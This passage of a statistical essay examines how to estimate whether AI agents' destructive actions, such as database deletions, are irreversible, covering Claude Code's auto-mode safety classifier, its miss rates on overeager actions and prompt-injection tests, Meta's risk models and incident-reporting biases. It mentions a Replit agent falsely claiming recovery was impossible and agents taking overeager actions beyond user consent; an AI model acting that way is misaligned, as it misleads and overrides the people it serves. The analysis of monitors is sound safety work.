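Even a precision of 13% may be good enough for deciding when to ask a person before deleting something. In the earlier example, the threshold for asking was a 1% probability of irreversibility. A flagged call here has a 13% probability of being irreversible and an unflagged one 0.08%, so the estimator puts most calls on the correct side of the threshold. That result depends on the person reliably catching mistakes when asked.

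### Training and testing with few positives

Accuracy is a poor measure when irreversible actions are rare, because a model that labels every action reversible would be right 99.2% of the time at Anthropic's base rate while missing every irreversible one.

With few positive examples, chance patterns also look like real ones. Suppose a researcher has 50 irreversible losses and 1,000 candidate features, such as particular words in a command. Each feature appears in 10% of all calls and has nothing to do with the outcome. A feature will appear in five of the 50 losses on average, but about 25 of the 1,000 will appear in ten or more by luck alone, and so will look at least twice as common among losses as elsewhere. With 500 losses, an unrelated feature would practically never look twice as common.

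Testing a model also requires positive examples, but the available ones have usually gone into the training set. To measure a miss rate of around 17% to within three percentage points, a company needs about 600 positive examples that the model has not seen. At a base rate of 0.8%, it would have to label about 75,000 random calls to find them. For irreversible mistakes, at the rate assumed above, it would have to label 7.5 million.

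### Auto mode: 52 real cases

Claude Code, the coding agent Grigorev was using when he lost his database, normally asks the user to approve commands. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages for calls that simple rules do not already allow. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower one rechecks whatever the first flags. The intervals here depend on the number of cases.

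| Test cases | Number | Error of the first stage | Error of both stages | 95% interval for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | 4% to 7% |

Anthropic knows the classifier's false-alarm rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but its miss rate on real dangerous actions could be anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three. Anthropic explains that it has only 52 such actions because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the classifier's first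 stage on this set, so that stage's 6.6% miss rate is probably optimistic.

That 6.6% is about 3.4 of 52 actions, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs. Repeating runs is sensible because a classifier built on a language model can classify the same action differently from one run to the next. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar classifier, looked for cases that the classifier allowed six times and blocked four times, and treated them as signs of an unclear policy or prompt.

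Anthropic calls an action overeager if it goes beyond what the user would approve, whether or not it can be undone. Searching a computer for other access keys is overeager even though it changes nothing, while sending an email that the user asked for is irreversible but not overeager. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. The 17% therefore mostly measures errors about consent. The classifier may be considerably better at recognising irreversible effects, but these data don't measure that.

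### Auto mode against 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding their review to auto mode would have blocked very few more.

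The interval for the 89% is about 87% to 91%, though it would be wider if many testers saw the same few commands. The testers were not working in their own environment, and they might have been more careful with a database they would have to rebuild themselves. Both figures also concern commands that somebody chose because they were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes, like the one that destroyed Grigorev's database, are often less obvious.

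These results change the earlier calculation about when to ask. If people catch only 13.6% of mistakes, asking is worthwhile only when the probability of irreversibility exceeds about 7%, and the estimator's 13% is still high enough. But testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught only about 5%. At that rate the threshold rises to 20%, and the average alarm is not worth the attention it takes. False alarms also add to the number of prompts, so an estimator with low precision may tire the people who answer them.

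Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleted rows in a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not accident rates, because the number of all sessions in which such harm could have happened is missing. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

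All of these numbers come from the company that makes the product. Outsiders ran parts of the testing, but Anthropic commissioned and reported it.

### When no failure has occurred yet

Many companies have no irreversible loss on record. By the rule of three, if $n$ independent trials produce no loss, the loss rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This is because a rate of $p$ produces no loss in $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. So 300 deletions without a loss show only that the rate is probably below 1%, and it would take 30,000 to show that it is probably below one in 10,000.

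The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested auto mode with 72 scenarios in which a web page or file contained hidden instructions for the agent. It ran each scenario ten times, and Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models. The bound for each model would be 0.4% if all 720 trials were independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, because there would then be only 72 independent trials.

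The rule also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the bound does not cover an attacker who adapts to the current model. Similarly, a thousand successful restores from backup are poor evidence that the next one will work after the database version changes. The rule also assumes that someone notices the failures, and nobody at GitLab noticed that the daily backups were failing.

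Even a valid bound may be too loose for the number of calls that agents make. Suppose that one call in 100,000 causes an irreversible loss. A test of 10,000 calls has a 90% chance of finding none, but 10 million calls in deployment would cause about 100. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make the same point about text, where events that developers never observe in testing can become prominent once a model is in wide use.

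Their remedy is importance sampling. They made a small story-writing model produce unusual text, such as passages that are very hard to read, much more often than it normally would. They then weighted each sample by its normal probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling, so a text produced 100 times too often gets a weight of one hundredth. The method requires calculating the model's probability for any text, up to constants that the researchers can estimate, but nobody can calculate the probability that a company's engineers will delete a production database.

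### Correcting a sample enriched with failures

A researcher can still oversample failures, by collecting every recorded loss and only a fraction of ordinary actions. A model fitted to such a sample will exaggerate the risk, but for logistic regression the correction is simple. In 2001 the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng described it for rare events such as wars:

$$\beta_0 = \hat\beta_0 - \ln\!\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

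Here $\hat\beta_0$ is the regression's fitted intercept and $\beta_0$ is its corrected value. The share of failures is $\tau$ in the population and $\bar y$ in the sample. The other coefficients need no correction if the chance of entering the sample depends only on whether the action failed.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which code changes at Meta would cause severe incidents that affect users. Their training data contained 1,981 harmful changes among 855,282, or about 431 harmless changes for each harmful one. They resampled the data to five harmless changes per harmful one. Subtracting $\ln(431/5) \approx 4.46$ from the intercept corrects for the resampling by dividing the predicted odds by about 86.

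| Risk in the enriched sample | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 17% (the average) | 0.23% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 9% |

Without the correction, a change with a risk of about 1% would appear to have a risk of about 50%. Abreu and colleagues did not need the correction because they only ranked the changes and held back the riskiest, and the correction does not affect the ranking. An agent that compares a probability with a threshold before it deletes something needs it.

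The correction requires $\tau$, which incident databases cannot provide because they contain no ordinary actions. Even a known $\tau$ can go out of date. At Meta, the share of harmful changes fell from 0.23% in the training data to 0.17% in the test data a few months later. If the mix of changes had stayed the same, a model corrected with the older figure would have predicted about 420 incidents in the test period, but there were 305.

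Changing the intercept does not correct the other coefficients. If people are more likely to write up deletions by AI agents than deletions by scripts, the model will overestimate the risk from agents. A new intercept applies the same shift to every action, so it does not remove that error. It also does not remove errors caused by wrong labels or by chance patterns in a small number of positives.

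### What Meta achieves with thousands of incidents

Few organisations have recorded as many failures as Meta or labelled them as well. Experts there review every severe incident and identify its cause, whereas most research on risky code changes has to guess the cause from the repairs that followed. Abreu and colleagues tested their models on 181,052 later changes. The older model was a logistic regression on about a dozen features, such as the number of files changed, the author's experience and earlier incidents in the same file. The best new model was a language model they trained first on Meta's past code changes and then on which of those changes caused incidents.

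| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the language model | Changes held back per incident caught, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch the same percentage of incidents, so both models did better than chance. But even among the riskiest 5% of changes, more than 99% were harmless. Abreu (2024) explains in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* that the team optimised for the share of incidents caught rather than for precision because incidents are so rare.

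The model is better at identifying safe changes than risky ones. The half of changes it rated safer accounted for only about 35 of the 305 incidents, or roughly one incident per 2,600 changes. Meta now uses the score to identify safe changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves low-risk changes after several automatic checks. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this difference does not measure the effect of automatic review on safety, because the system selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble.

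Meta's agents make routine code changes by following runbooks, which are prompts written in advance for one kind of task. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and has produced a minimum number of changes. By the rule of three, it takes 1,500 changes without an incident to show that a runbook's incident rate is no higher than an average of 0.2%. Some busy runbooks may produce up to 2,000 changes a day and could reach that number quickly, but a rarely used one might never reach it.

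Other results from Meta are harder to compare. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) examines periods, such as holidays, when the company restricts code changes. Restricting the parts of the code that experts listed as most important would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A statistical model that held back the same share would have caught 60.8%. In the winter of 2023, the company used such a model to hold back only 16% of changes and had 52% fewer incidents than a year earlier, despite 42% more changes. Much else could have changed between the two winters, so the model may explain only part of the drop.

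Adams and colleagues say the score aims, for example, to catch 60% of incidents by flagging 10% of changes, but they do not present this as a test result. Two months later, in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) still cited the earlier figure of just over 40% and wrote that prediction models "tend to perform poorly" on events this rare. They tried to make each warning easier to check by highlighting the parts of a change that the model weighted most. Two highlighted blocks covered the lines that caused the outage in 54% of cases, and reviewers had to read about a quarter of the changed lines.

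Rarity also makes it hard to test whether warnings prevent incidents. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. Assigning an extra reviewer increased by 9.56% the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold, but that threshold is based on predicted risk, not actual incidents. If incidents were as common as in the riskiest 5% of the 2024 test, each half of the trial would have had about 66, and it would have been hard to distinguish even a 25% reduction from chance.

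Meta's score predicts harm, and engineers can fully repair many severe incidents, so a model that predicts irreversibility would have even fewer positive cases. But engineers can clear a warning on their change by adding a plan for safe rollback, such as a switch that turns the new code off. This is a good use for an estimator with many false alarms, because the plan makes the change easier to undo even when the warning was wrong.

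### Pooling records and inventing cases

If ten companies pooled 52 cases each, all of the same kind, the interval around a 17% miss rate would narrow from 9–30% to about 14–20%. Abreu and colleagues provide some evidence that pooling can work. They applied their language model, without retraining, to another organisation within Meta that had 160 incidents. It caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of them at the three levels, nearly as large a share as in the organisation whose data it was trained on. But the two organisations share tools, review procedures and a definition of a severe incident.

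Whether a deletion is final depends on the means of recovery, such as backups, and these differ between companies. Suppose that 1% of deletions are irreversible at a company with good backups and 20% at one without. A model fitted to equal numbers of deletions from both, with no field for backups, would predict 10.5% for each, which is about ten times the true rate at the first company and about half the true rate at the second. It seems best to pool only records that describe the means of recovery, learn from them which features matter, and fit the intercept separately for each company, using its own logs. Near misses could add more real cases.

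Synthetic cases take little effort to produce, but they may be easier than real ones, or different in other ways. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the invented leaks and 17% of the real overeager actions, and the intervals around the two rates do not overlap. A team that had only the thousand synthetic cases would have had a precise miss rate for invented leaks but would not have known the rate for real overeager actions.

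Synthetic cases are more useful for finding what an estimator overlooks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the situation, such as whether a code repository was public and the state of the work in it. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as rates for real traffic. Synthetic cases cannot supply a base rate either, because whoever writes them decides how many are dangerous.

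## Which failures get written down

People who write up real failures are also more likely to describe the loss of a company's bookings than the loss of a table that an engineer restored within hours. Reporting bias, the distortion from recording some kinds of event more often than others, can make a learned probability ten times too high even if every report is accurate.

### How 5% becomes 51%

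Suppose people and agents make 1,000 destructive errors in a year, 50 of them irreversible. Suppose also that victims report 60% of the irreversible errors but only 3% of the errors they recover from.

| | Irreversible | Recovered | Share irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Reporting rate | 60% | 3% | |
| Reports | 30 | 28.5 | 51% |

An estimator fitted to these reports would learn that about half of all destructive errors are final.

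The correction is easiest in odds. Let $q$ be the true share of irreversible errors, $q_R$ the share among reports, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ the reporting rates for irreversible and recovered errors. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_R}{1-q_R} \div \frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

The reported odds are 30 to 28.5, or 1.053. The ratio of the reporting rates is 60/3 = 20, and dividing by it gives odds of 0.0526, or a share of 5%. In a logistic regression, the equivalent correction is to subtract $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ from the intercept. The correction for a sample enriched with failures works the same way, but a researcher who builds such a sample knows how many ordinary cases they left out.

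With an incident database nobody knows that, and the ratio has to come from outside it. If 51% of all errors were irreversible and people reported every kind equally often, the database would have exactly the same proportions. The corrected share depends heavily on the ratio one assumes:

| Assumed ratio of reporting rates | Corrected share irreversible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
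| 20 | 5% |
| 40 | 2.6% |

The ratio can also differ between kinds of error. Suppose that deletions by AI agents are newsworthy, so victims report 12% of those they recover from, and still 60% of the irreversible ones. If 5% of deletions are irreversible whether an agent or a script made them, 21% of the reported agent deletions will be irreversible, compared with 51% of the reported script deletions. The estimator would make agents' deletions look easier to undo only because victims reported more of the recoveries. Each kind of error therefore needs its own ratio.

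### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, shows how strongly the route to publication can shape the numbers. It describes 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 of them as duplicates. Every record needed a retrievable web page and a verbatim quotation establishing the event, and they set aside 52 leads that lacked these. One curator chose the labels. A second person checked them all but could see the curator's choices, so the check doesn't measure how closely two people would agree independently.

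The registry distinguishes realised harm, which a real party suffered, from a demonstration that harm was possible.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Somebody suffered harm in 179 of the 202 field and safety-failure records, but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share of records with harm, 38%, therefore depends mainly on how many weaknesses researchers publish. If they had published twice as many, with the same low rate of harm, the share would have been 24%, even though the agents would have been no safer.

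Kumar and colleagues mostly analyse the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, with an ordinary 95% interval of 20% to 29%. When they removed the largest source, an independent research site that supplied 75 records, none involving realised harm, the share rose to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it was 40%. Both figures lie outside the interval because it accounts for chance but not for which incidents a few prolific publishers tend to report.

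Differences in how the records were published may also explain much of the apparent link between autonomy and harm. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but disclosures and demonstrations make up 92% of the assistant records and only 44% of those about fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level of autonomy in the full registry the same mix of publication routes, the shares with realised harm became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. They don't treat these adjusted shares as reliable estimates either, because some of the groups used to calculate them contain only one or two records.

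The registry is of little direct use for studying irreversibility. The sources contain too little information about reversibility, the agent's authority and financial losses to analyse those fields. The agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487 records, and the sources for 390 don't report whether a safeguard worked. Records of realised harm can't serve as positive examples of irreversibility, because they include failures that were later reversed. For example, Kumar and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as a case of real data loss, although Lemkin's rollback worked.

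Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Such a company benefits from a long list of agent failures, so their choices about what to collect and how to label it deserve more suspicion than their arithmetic. They do, however, state that no count in the list is an estimate of how often agents fail.

Older databases also depend on a few people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that seven names, one of them "Anonymous", account for just over 70% of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. Reporting was voluntary and brought no reward. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the most frequent submitters are or were the database's own editors, which helps explain the concentration.

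Companies rarely add their own account of an incident. This is a more serious problem for recovery data, because usually only the company or its host can say whether a lost database was recovered. The editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one.

### Finding the reporting rate from outside

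Measuring a reporting rate requires a list of failures that does not depend on anyone having reported them. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) describes how the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) made such a list for hospitals. CMS runs Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. Reviewers read the medical records of 770 Medicare patients, a nationally representative sample of those who left hospital in October 2018, and identified 299 cases in which care had harmed a patient. They then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems contained each case.

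Hospitals gave information on 266 of the 299 harm events. Their surveillance systems had captured 94 of these (35%) and missed 49%. For the remaining 16%, it was unclear whether the systems had captured the event, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. An audit published in 2012 found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events, so the systems have probably improved since then.

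The hospitals attributed most missed events to staff not recognizing harm, rather than to concealment. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they regarded them as known complications or side effects. In another 20%, staff could not separate the event from the patient's illness. Software teams may similarly fail to record a failure when they treat restoring a table as routine maintenance.

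The audit also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, so irreversible losses may not always dominate the records the way they do in the worked example. Inside an organisation, the ratio of reporting rates may be close to 1. The ratio may differ for published incidents, because a journalist has to find the story interesting, but the audit did not measure publication.

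A cloud host could copy the design. It would draw destructive errors from its own logs and support files, determine which data was recovered, and look for each case in the public databases. Suppose it traces 50 irreversible errors and finds reports of 30, then traces 300 recovered errors and finds reports of nine. The estimated ratio of the two reporting rates is 20, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 40. If 51% of the reports in a database describe irreversible errors, that interval implies that between 2.6% and 9.4% of all destructive errors are irreversible, ignoring chance variation in the database. A random sample of errors would give that share directly, but the ratio is still useful because it lets an estimator use the detail in thousands of reports that the host did not have to investigate.

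### Failures that leave nobody to report them

Even an audit can only trace failures that left some evidence. Survivorship bias arises because only systems, records or organisations that survive a failure can supply data. Unlike reporting bias, it can occur without anyone deciding to stay silent.

A deletion can erase its own record, as when an agent wipes the disk that holds the server's logs. The broadest deletions are the most likely to do this. Grigorev's accident deleted the servers and snapshots as well as the database, and he could still look up the missing backup only because AWS kept its event log elsewhere.

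A small business that loses the only copy of its customers' records may close, and its former staff then have little reason to publish a postmortem. GitLab's account of its failed backups exists partly because the company stayed in business.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 irreversible errors in the worked example destroyed either the evidence or the company. Victims report 60% of the other 30, which gives 18 reports, compared with 28.5 reports of recovered errors. A researcher who studies the surviving companies finds that they are 20 times as likely to report an irreversible error as a recovered one. Adjusting for that ratio gives an irreversible share of 3.1%. This removes the reporting bias, which made the share look too high, but the result is now too low because it leaves out the 20 errors that no one could report. Those missing cases are probably the worst ones.

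Successful recoveries can also go unrecorded. An engineer who restores a table in two minutes may not open a ticket, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that work. This makes irreversible losses look more common than they are, while destroyed logs and closed companies make them look rarer, and the two effects may not cancel out.

Both gaps are easier to close before an accident than after. A company can send its logs to a separate system where the agent has no permission to delete anything, and have the restore program record each successful use. If a company has closed, its cloud host's records may be the only ones left.

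### Learning from labelled losses and unlabelled errors

A host's log might list 1,000 errors without showing how they ended, while public reports identify 30 of them as irreversible. The other 970 could include 20 irreversible losses that nobody reported, so they can't all be labelled reversible. Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave the standard solution. Let $x$ be the features of a case, $y = 1$ if it is irreversible and $s = 1$ if it has a positive label, here a report of an irreversible loss. An ordinary classifier trained to separate labelled cases from all the others estimates $p(s=1 \mid x)$. The quantity of interest is

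$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(s=1 \mid x)}{c}, \qquad c = p(s=1 \mid y=1)$$

Here $c$ is the share of irreversible losses that people report. In the example, 3% of errors have a positive label and $c$ is 0.6, so the true rate of irreversible losses is 5%. The calculation does not need the reporting rate for recovered errors, because the log gives the total number of errors, which a database of reports does not.

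Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging the classifier's output over labelled cases held out of training. In a test with artificial data, they got 0.193 from 20 such cases, when the true value was 0.2. The estimate is exact only if the features of a positive case leave no doubt that it is positive, which is unlikely for deletions. Suppose that $c$ is 0.6 and that half the deletions of some kind are irreversible, but the log omits backups and so doesn't show which half. The classifier's output for each deletion is then 0.3, the method gives 0.3 as the estimate of $c$, and the corrected risk comes out as 100% when it should be 50%. It seems safer to get $c$ from an outside audit.

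The method also assumes that every labelled case is truly positive. The OECD's incident monitor violates this assumption, since it listed data as lost after the owners had recovered it. If ten of the reported recoveries in the example had the same mistake, the estimate would rise from 5% to 6.7%.

### When severity decides who reports

The formula depends on a stronger assumption, which Elkan and Noto call "selected completely at random". Every irreversible loss must be equally likely to be reported, whatever its features. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that real data often violate this. A medical record contains a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor, and whether they did depends partly on how severe their symptoms were.

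Suppose that half of the 1,000 errors hit large live systems and half hit small private projects. Victims report 90% of the irreversible losses on live systems, because customers notice, and 15% of those on private projects. Overall, they report 30 of the 50 irreversible losses, so $c$ is still 0.6.

| | Live systems | Private projects |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 500 |
| Irreversible losses | 30 | 20 |
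| Reported losses | 27 | 3 |
| True risk | 6% | 4% |
| Estimated risk with $c = 0.6$ | 9% | 1% |

The mistake is hard to notice because the average is still correct. But the estimator produces a ninefold difference in risk where the true risk is only one and a half times as high, and an agent relying on it would be careless with private projects, which may well have the worst backups.

Anyone who can assemble even a modest unbiased list of losses can check the assumption. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) explains that, if the assumption holds, labelled cases should have the same distribution of features as all positive cases. Here 90% of reported losses come from live systems, compared with 60% of all losses, so the assumption fails.

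Bekker and colleagues replace the constant $c$ with a reporting probability that depends on the features, the propensity score:

$$e(x) = p(s=1 \mid y=1,\, x)$$

Each reported loss then stands for $1/e(x)$ losses. The 27 reports from live systems count as 27/0.9 = 30 losses, and the three from private projects count as 3/0.15 = 20, which are the true numbers. But the estimate for private projects is unstable: each report counts as nearly seven losses, so one report more or fewer changes the estimate by a third.

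Estimating $e(x)$ is difficult. If it can take any value for any case, a missing report may mean either that the loss was recoverable or that people rarely report such losses. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that reporting depends on fewer features than the outcome does. For databases, reporting might depend on the number of affected customers, while recovery depends on the age and location of the backups. This separation is doubtful, though, because large companies tend to have both more customers and better backups, and people have more reason to write about a loss when it is final.

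Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, allow both probabilities to depend on all the features, but fix the shape of the curves. They assume

$$p(s=1 \mid x) = \sigma(\beta^{\top}x)\;\sigma(\gamma^{\top}x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ describes the outcome and $\gamma$ describes reporting. They prove that the data determine the parameters if the two sets differ. Since the product is the same in either order, a researcher still needs outside knowledge to decide which curve is the risk and which is the reporting. The result also depends on both curves really being logistic, and few people would stake a production database on that.

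*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) shows how to estimate the ratio between two groups' rates without knowing either rate, again provided that all labelled cases are real. A company could use such a ratio to help choose between two cloud hosts, but an agent couldn't use it to determine whether a deletion is above the threshold for asking a person.

### Giving a range instead

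A researcher who distrusts all these assumptions can report the range of values the data allow. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) does this for early COVID-19, when the people tested were not a random sample. It starts from the worst case and narrows the range with limits on how selective the testing could have been. Knowing only the direction of the selection narrowed the range considerably, and fairly early in the pandemic the resulting bounds ruled out a fatality rate like flu's.

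The same reasoning applies to the original example, with 1,000 logged errors, 30 reported as irreversible and about 28 as recovered. The unreported errors could all have been recovered, or they could all have been irreversible.

| Assumption about reporting | Possible share irreversible |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 97% |
| People report irreversible errors at least as often as recovered ones | 3% to 51% |
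| They report them at least five times as often | 3% to 17% |

A range can be enough for a decision. The threshold was 1% for asking a reliable person, about 7% for asking Anthropic's testers, and 20% for asking tired testers. A range of 3% to 17% justifies asking the reliable person but not the tired testers, and it doesn't settle whether to ask Anthropic's testers. Without a log of all errors, the range in the first row would be 0% to 100%, because a database of reports gives no limit on how many errors went unreported.

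### What a duty to report would change

Because voluntary reporting is uneven, Agarwal and Nene recommend laws that require or encourage it. How much such a law would help an irreversibility estimator depends on which incidents it covers. If a law requires reports only of irreversible losses and raises their reporting rate from 60% to 95%, the worked example has 47.5 reports of irreversible errors and still 28.5 of recovered ones. Irreversible errors then rise from 51% to 62.5% of reports, even further from their true share of 5% of all errors. The extra reports are still useful because they make the list of positive examples almost complete and bring $c$ close to 1, but estimating risk from them also requires a count of all errors.

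*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes the European Union AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which applies to reporting on high-risk AI systems. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only the infrastructure clause mentions irreversibility, and it requires the disruption to be serious as well.

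A power grid failure that engineers fully reverse would not count under that clause, although it might under another. An estimator for infrastructure would therefore get examples of irreversible failures without the recovered ones it needs for comparison. The clause also doesn't specify who must be unable to reverse the disruption, or by when. A company that has to decide whether a disruption is irreversible while its staff are still looking for a backup is labelling a censored outcome. The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions would probably fall outside the clause, since neither car rental software nor a course platform is critical infrastructure.

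Hospital reporting can be incomplete even when the law requires it. Of the 94 harm events that hospitals' own systems had captured, 15 met a federal or state reporting requirement, and HHS OIG found that hospitals had reported five of those. State rules often focus on the most serious harm, yet hospitals had reported only one of the eight events those rules covered. The seven unreported events included two cases of permanent harm and two that contributed to a death. With only eight cases, the true reporting rate under state rules could be anywhere from almost zero to about half. For the federal requirements, staff had wrongly believed that an event did not qualify or could not establish whether anyone had reported it.

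For comparison, hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the 79 events that no rule covered. That count excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which are confidential by law. Altogether, 12 of the 266 events (4.5%) are known to have reached an outside body. Anyone learning from those 12 would have a poor picture of patient harm.

A better reporting duty for this purpose would cover every destructive error above a fixed size, whether or not the loss was recovered. If victims reported 80% of both irreversible and recovered errors, the irreversible share of reports would still be the true 5%. The form would need a field for the outcome. The schema that Agarwal and Nene propose has 30 fields, including severity, causes and eight kinds of harm, but none for whether anybody restored what was lost. Somebody would also have to update the outcome field once the last backup had expired.

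## What the records cannot show: the outcome of the other choice

Even if the law required victims to report every destructive error and its final outcome, each report would contain only the outcome of the choice that was made. A report of a dropped table doesn't show what would have happened if the engineer had renamed the table instead, which statisticians call a counterfactual outcome. Records of deletions lack three such outcomes, and each missing outcome causes a different error in an irreversibility estimator.

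### Another action, another recovery, a blocked command

One gap in the records is what would have happened if engineers had taken a different action in the same situation. If they run a forced clean-up command mostly on servers whose disks are already failing, the records don't show how the ordinary command would have performed on those servers. An estimator without information about the disks will overstate the forced command's risk on healthy servers and understate the ordinary command's risk on failing ones, because of the same confounding as in the sepsis records.

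The records can also list a loss as final because nobody tried the recovery method that would have worked. If Lemkin had accepted the Replit agent's claim that recovery was impossible, his case might have entered the records as a final loss. Such errors only add to the count of final losses, so the estimator will overstate irreversibility. If 10 of 100 losses are truly final and the victims of nine others give up too early, the estimated share of final losses will be 19% instead of 10%.

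When a safeguard blocks an action, the action has no outcome, and the error depends on how the researcher codes the case. Coding blocked actions as harmless, because no data disappeared, teaches the estimator that the most dangerous commands are safe. Coding them as irreversible teaches it to reproduce the safeguard's decisions, including its mistakes. If the researcher leaves them out, the estimator learns only from the actions the safeguard allowed, which are mostly the safer ones.

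### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this last difficulty using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges release the people they consider safe. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a closely related problem in medicine has long been called verification bias, which arises when doctors establish who has a disease only among the patients they send for a definitive test.

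Let $Y=1$ mean that an action is irreversible, $X$ be the recorded features, and $D=1$ mean that somebody allowed the action. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model fitted to records of allowed actions estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, whereas the user wants $P(Y=1 \mid X)$.

Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 requests to delete databases. Some of the databases have a broken backup, and the engineer usually knows which ones.

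| | Backup works | Backup is broken | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions requested | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Irreversible if all of them went ahead | 9 (1%) | 80 (80%) | 89 (8.9%) |
| Deletions that the engineer allowed | 800 | 10 | 810 |
| Irreversible losses in the log | 8 | 8 | 16 (2.0%) |

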